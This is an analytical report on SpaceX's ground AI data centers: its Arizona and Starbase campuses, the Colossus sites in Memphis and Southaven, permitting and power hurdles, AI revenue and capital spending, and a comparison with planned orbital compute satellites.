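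According to the same unnamed people, SpaceX had looked at several sites in recent months and sent some of its data center staff to Texas. It was considering building several data centers from scratch and converting an existing warehouse. SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters and had not confirmed the project when eWeek's *SpaceX Plans New Texas AI Data Center, Report Says* appeared the next day.

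Some public evidence supported the story. SpaceX had advertised infrastructure jobs in Austin, Bastrop and Conroe. According to 卜, in *马斯克继续加码！SpaceX AI在德克萨斯州布局大数据中心，规模或超孟菲斯设施*, Charles Liang, the head of the server maker Supermicro, had written on X in June that his company was helping SpaceX build another gigawatt-size data center within a year, but he did not say where.

### The two sites SpaceX has named

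SpaceX's first large proposal to become public after July was a campus near Willcox Playa, a dry lake bed in Cochise County, Arizona. *SpaceX proposes massive data center in Southern Arizona* (Migoya, 2026) reported on November 6 that the campus would be the state's largest data center. Six days later, SpaceX said it would spend roughly $50 billion there and more than $24 billion on a second campus at Starbase, its launch site in South Texas (Reuters, *SpaceX plans over $74 billion investment in Texas, Arizona AI campuses*, 2026).

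The project The Information described in July may not be at Starbase. Austin, Bastrop and Conroe are all roughly 300 miles from Starbase, so SpaceX could still have another Texas site in mind.

The Arizona campus could grow to 6 gigawatts, and the Texas one would generate its own power, according to Free Press Journal's *SpaceX Announces Massive $74 Billion Investment To Build Two AI Supercomputing Campuses*. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk wants to build a s $24 billion gas-powered AI supercomputer* puts the Texas site at 10 gigawatts. The announced budgets are too small for those sizes. At Forethought's figure of $25.6 billion per gigawatt, the computers alone would cost about $154 billion in Arizona, three times the announced investment. In Texas, $24 billion for 10 gigawatts is $2.4 billion per gigawatt, less than SpaceX spent per gigawatt on construction at Colossus II, according to a figure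 it has since deleted. Either the budgets cover only a first phase, or they exclude the computers and probably the power plant.

Neither campus has all its approvals. On December 9, Cochise County's planning and zoning commission is to hear the Arizona application, and Starbase is to hold a hearing on a tax agreement, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX's $74 Billion-Plus Computing Plans Face Hearings in Two States* (2026).

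### What a site needs, and how long it takes

The University of Texas's *Data Center White Paper* lists energy, transmission lines, land, water and workers as the things a developer has to coordinate. For a campus of about a gigawatt in the United States, the main steps take roughly this long:

| Step | Usual time | How SpaceX has handled it |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring land | 1–6 months | Took over an empty factory in Memphis |
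| Connecting to the grid | 3–7 years if the site needs new lines | Supplemented the grid with gas turbines |
| Building a permanent gas plant | 3–5 years, including the wait for turbines | Is developing one in Mississippi |
| Arranging cooling water | 1–3 years for a treatment plant | Postponed one in Memphis, plans dry cooling in Arizona |
| Getting an air permit | 6–18 months | Ran temporary turbines before it had permits |
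| Winning local approval | 2–12 months | Faces hearings in both states |

These steps can overlap, so the slowest one, usually getting power, largely determines the opening date. A developer can buy a ranch in a few weeks, but a utility has to study whether its network can carry another gigawatt, order large transformers and often build a transmission line across other people's property.

Texas attracts data centers partly because companies can build their own energy infrastructure there relatively easily, the Texas Tribune reports. But an on-site gas plant still needs a pipeline, turbines and an air permit. Federal law gives regulators up to a year to decide on the permit after they receive a complete application.

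Water is easier to design around. Many data centers cool themselves by evaporating water, which is cheap but can use millions of gallons a day at this scale. Dry cooling sends warm liquid through outdoor radiators with fans, which takes little water but more electricity, especially on hot afternoons. SpaceX's choice of dry cooling removes one likely objection in a desert county but slightly increases the Arizona campus's demand for power.

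Local approval is likely to be much harder in Cochise County, Arizona, than at Starbase, a company town whose elected officials have come from SpaceX's workforce. SpaceX has promised the county about 5,500 construction jobs and 1,000 permanent ones, and said the project could cut the bills of local electric cooperatives' members by up to 20%. A large customer can lower everyone's rates by sharing the fixed cost of the network, but only if it stays long enough to pay for the new lines and power plants it needs. *Elon Musk's SpaceX is betting $74 billion on AI data centers* (Occhino, 2026) identifies who pays for the power as the main question in both states.

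The Democrat Gina Hinojosa won the Texas governorship in November, and Tom's Hardware expects her to make things harder for the project. The Information's *The Blue Wave May Not Stop Musk’s Texas Data Center Ambitions* is more doubtful. The governor appoints the commissioners who oversee air permits, but their six-year terms end at different times, so Hinojosa could not replace them all at once.

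### How SpaceX built Colossus so quickly

A company can shorten some of these steps by taking over an existing building, as xAI did for the first of SpaceX's Colossus data centers. The building is a former Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis with 785,000 square feet of floor space on 217 acres. CoStar (2026) reports that xAI has occupied it since June 2024 and that a SpaceX affiliate has since bought it for $185 million. It already had a roof, industrial zoning and a power connection, so xAI could begin by installing equipment. xAI says its first 100,000 GPUs were running after 122 days.

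Colossus II took longer. xAI acquired the land in March 2025 and the data center came online ten months later, in January 2026, according to *Musk* (2026), a news article on SpaceX's search for computing customers. SpaceX's 91-day figure for the first cluster must therefore cover only part of the work, though ten months is still very fast for a site of this size.

Colossus II was also less complete than Musk suggested. He said it offered 1 gigawatt at launch, but satellite images from that January reportedly showed enough cooling equipment for only 350 megawatts. In its stock-listing document, SpaceX calculates "nameplate" capacity by multiplying the number of installed GPUs by the power each would draw, so the total includes GPUs still waiting for cooling or electricity. The document notes that this figure does not represent actual consumption.

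Much of the speed came from gas turbines on trailers, which can start producing power within months of delivery. Their exhaust contains nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and temporary units often lack the pollution controls of a permanent plant. In spring 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs of the first Colossus. xAI had no air permits for them and relied on an exemption for temporary equipment. The county permitted 15 turbines that July.

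The dispute then moved across the state line to Southaven, Mississippi, where a SpaceX power plant feeds one of the Memphis data centers. By July 2026, regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines there, more than double the number the company previously acknowledged, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. SpaceX is also developing a permanent gas plant in Mississippi with Houston-based Solaris Energy Infrastructure.

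SpaceX has also run into trouble over water use and construction permits. Earlier this year, it postponed an $80 million wastewater recycling plant, 卜 reports, which angered residents already worried about the company's water use. In October, SpaceX disclosed that Mississippi regulators say it began construction at three Southaven sites before getting the required stormwater permits. Baxtel's *xAI* puts the potential penalty at up to $6.1 million. Anthropic pays SpaceX that much rent in less than four hours, so such a fine gives SpaceX little reason to wait for a permit.

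A court order or organized opposition in a county could delay SpaceX more than a fine would. SpaceX may also be changing how it builds. The Information's *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion* describes a new team of rocket engineers whose approach differs from the rush to build the first Colossus. SpaceX is still expanding around Memphis, though, and bought another 10 acres in Southaven in July, according to Hardiman (2026) in *SpaceXAI buys 10 acres in Southaven*.

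### What the AI business spends and earns

SpaceX's AI segment includes Grok, the social network X and the data centers. Its revenue has grown very quickly in 2026, mostly because SpaceX began renting computing to other companies:

| Period | AI revenue | AI capital spending | Spending per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, full year | $3.2 billion | $12.7 billion | $4.00 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $0.8 billion | $7.7 billion | $9.40 |
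| Second quarter | $2.6 billion | $15.8 billion | $6.20 |
| Third quarter | $7.6 billion | $16.4 billion | $2.20 |

The 2025 figures are from Tunguz, an investor who analyzed the stock-listing document, and the second-quarter figures are from SiliconANGLE (2026). EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) gives the third-quarter figures. SpaceX invested about $40 billion in AI in those nine months and took in about $11 billion.

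The third quarter was the first since the stock listing in which AI brought in more revenue than Starlink. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that SpaceX also made its first operating profit since going public. Gerut attributes the growth to computing leases, Grok and the purchase of Cursor, an AI coding tool. Part of the increase was therefore revenue that SpaceX acquired with Cursor.

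The leases are unusually profitable, if SpaceX's account is right. Its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, told investors in August that new computing equipment was paying for itself in less than a year (Constellation Research's *SpaceX’s Q2 takeaways*). SemiAnalysis reached a similar conclusion, expecting SpaceX to charge $30 million to $50 million per megawatt a year because it can deliver large amounts of computing within three to five months, sooner than anyone else. Anthropic's rent, about $31 million per megawatt a year, is more than Forethought's estimate of the hardware's cost, so the payback claim is believable as long as the shortage keeps rents this high.

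Johnsen's forecast for December will be an early test. SpaceX expected December revenue to reach an annual rate of $100 billion, or $8.3 billion for the month. AI made up more than half of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, so the whole company took in less than $15.1 billion that quarter, or about $5 billion a month. To meet the forecast, December revenue would have to be at least 65% higher than that monthly average.

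SpaceX also depends heavily on two customers, Google and Anthropic, which both compete with Grok. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs, and Anthropic $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000. Google's price per GPU is more than twice Anthropic's, probably because it gets newer chips. At full price, the two contracts bring in $6.5 billion a quarter. The analyst Craig Moffett argued after the third-quarter results that SpaceX needs customers outside the technology industry to justify its spending.

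### The ground data centers beside the first satellites

SpaceX had 1.4 gigawatts of nameplate computing capacity on the ground at the end of June 2026, up from 0.4 gigawatts a year earlier. The GPUs it has agreed to rent to Anthropic and Google would use about 650 megawatts if each draws 1.5 kilowatts, nearly half of the June total. New Project Media reports that SpaceX also plans to reserve most of its future capacity for outside customers, though Musk has said the company can take back rented computing when it needs to.

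The table converts these amounts into AI1 satellites at their average of 120 kilowatts:

| Computing capacity | Power | Equivalent in AI1 satellites |
|---|---|---|
| First hundred AI1s | 12 MW | 100 |
| First thousand AI1s | 120 MW | 1,000 |
| GPUs rented to Anthropic and Google | about 650 MW | 5,400 |
| All SpaceX ground computing, June 2026 | 1,400 MW | 11,700 |
| SpaceX's target for the end of 2026 | over 2,000 MW | over 16,700 |
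| Arizona campus at full size | 6,000 MW | 50,000 |
| Musk's target for the end of 2027 | nearly 10,000 MW | about 80,000 |

The comparison slightly favors the ground, because nameplate capacity is closer to a satellite's peak power than to its average. Using AI1's 150-kilowatt peak instead would reduce the number of equivalent satellites by a fifth, which makes little difference at this scale. Between March and June, SpaceX added 400 megawatts on the ground, or about 4.4 megawatts a day. At that pace, it would add as much capacity as the first hundred satellites in under three days and as much as the first thousand in four weeks.

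Musk's plans for 2027 would widen the gap. On the August call, he gave a tentative target of 20 gigawatts of power and cooling by the end of 2027, but thought 15 more likely after delays (Fortune (2026)). The computing target is separate, and Musk described it as closer to 10 gigawatts than 5 (Bavto (2026)). SpaceX builds power and cooling before it installs the chips.

Going from 2 to 10 gigawatts in a year would mean adding eight times as much as SpaceX did in the year to June 2026. In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) consider even SpaceX's newer estimate of about 13 gigawatts possible. By November, they had found 3.6 gigawatts under construction and identified sites for more than 9. SpaceX could easily miss these targets by years and still have far more computing on the ground than in orbit. If it reached only 3 gigawatts by the end of 2027, a thousand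 AI1s would add 4% to that.

### Why build on the ground if orbit is the future?

SpaceX's search for land weakens the argument that Earth is running out of room for data centers. When SpaceX applied to launch its satellites, CoStar linked the plan to land and energy becoming harder to find. Within four months of the July report, SpaceX had named two sites that might eventually hold 16 gigawatts. Land is hardly the constraint, since even at 1,000 acres per gigawatt, somewhat more than the first Colossus site uses, 100 gigawatts would occupy less than 0.1% of Texas.

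Power is a better argument for orbit. A company would not install 69 temporary turbines beside a town if it could get the same electricity from the grid. According to The Information, Musk predicted in late August that American data centers would face a major power shortfall in 2027, after the publication reported that SpaceX was setting up a factory for turbine blades. The forecast suits SpaceX's interests, because Musk sells both rockets and scarce computing. But the company's conduct around Memphis is good evidence that electricity is slow to get. It is also evidence that a determined company can get a gigawatt anyway, with some harm to its neighbors.

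The timing fits the idea that ground data centers will cover the years before orbital ones are ready. The Real Deal reports that Musk wants the satellite factory to reach "reasonable volume" by the end of 2027, and Google's lease runs until 2029. If new ground equipment does pay for itself within a year, SpaceX can install it now even if it expects Starmind to succeed.

But the new campuses look too permanent to be only a stopgap. SpaceX promises lasting jobs in Arizona, and data center buildings and power lines can serve for decades. Morgan Stanley expects computing in orbit to cost $6.50 per watt in 2031, against $6.80 in a ground data center with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to IT之家's *马斯克SpaceXAI正计划在得州建设大型AI数据中心，对标孟菲斯算力集群* (2026). These are probably yearly costs, since the chips alone cost several times as much. A 4% saving gives SpaceX little reason to abandon the campuses, especially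 since Blackwell will be an old design by 2031. If the bank is wrong and orbit becomes much cheaper, SpaceX could move its newest chips there. Arizona's cooperatives would then need contracts that make SpaceX keep paying for the power lines.

Data centers on the ground and in orbit could also do different work. Training will have to stay on the ground even if Starmind succeeds. The need for training explains some of the expansion but probably not most of it, because customers can also use rented GPUs for inference, the work SpaceX wants to do in orbit. The two kinds of data center would then compete for the same customers.

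SpaceX's data centers on Earth and in orbit already compete for the same chips. A thousand AI1s would carry 72,000 GPUs. On the ground, those GPUs would earn about $280 million a month at Anthropic's price, or $600 million at Google's. SpaceX would give up that income for every month the satellites spent in testing or waiting for a rocket. As long as rents stay near this level, it makes financial sense for SpaceX to fill every building it can power with GPUs before sending large numbers of them to orbit.
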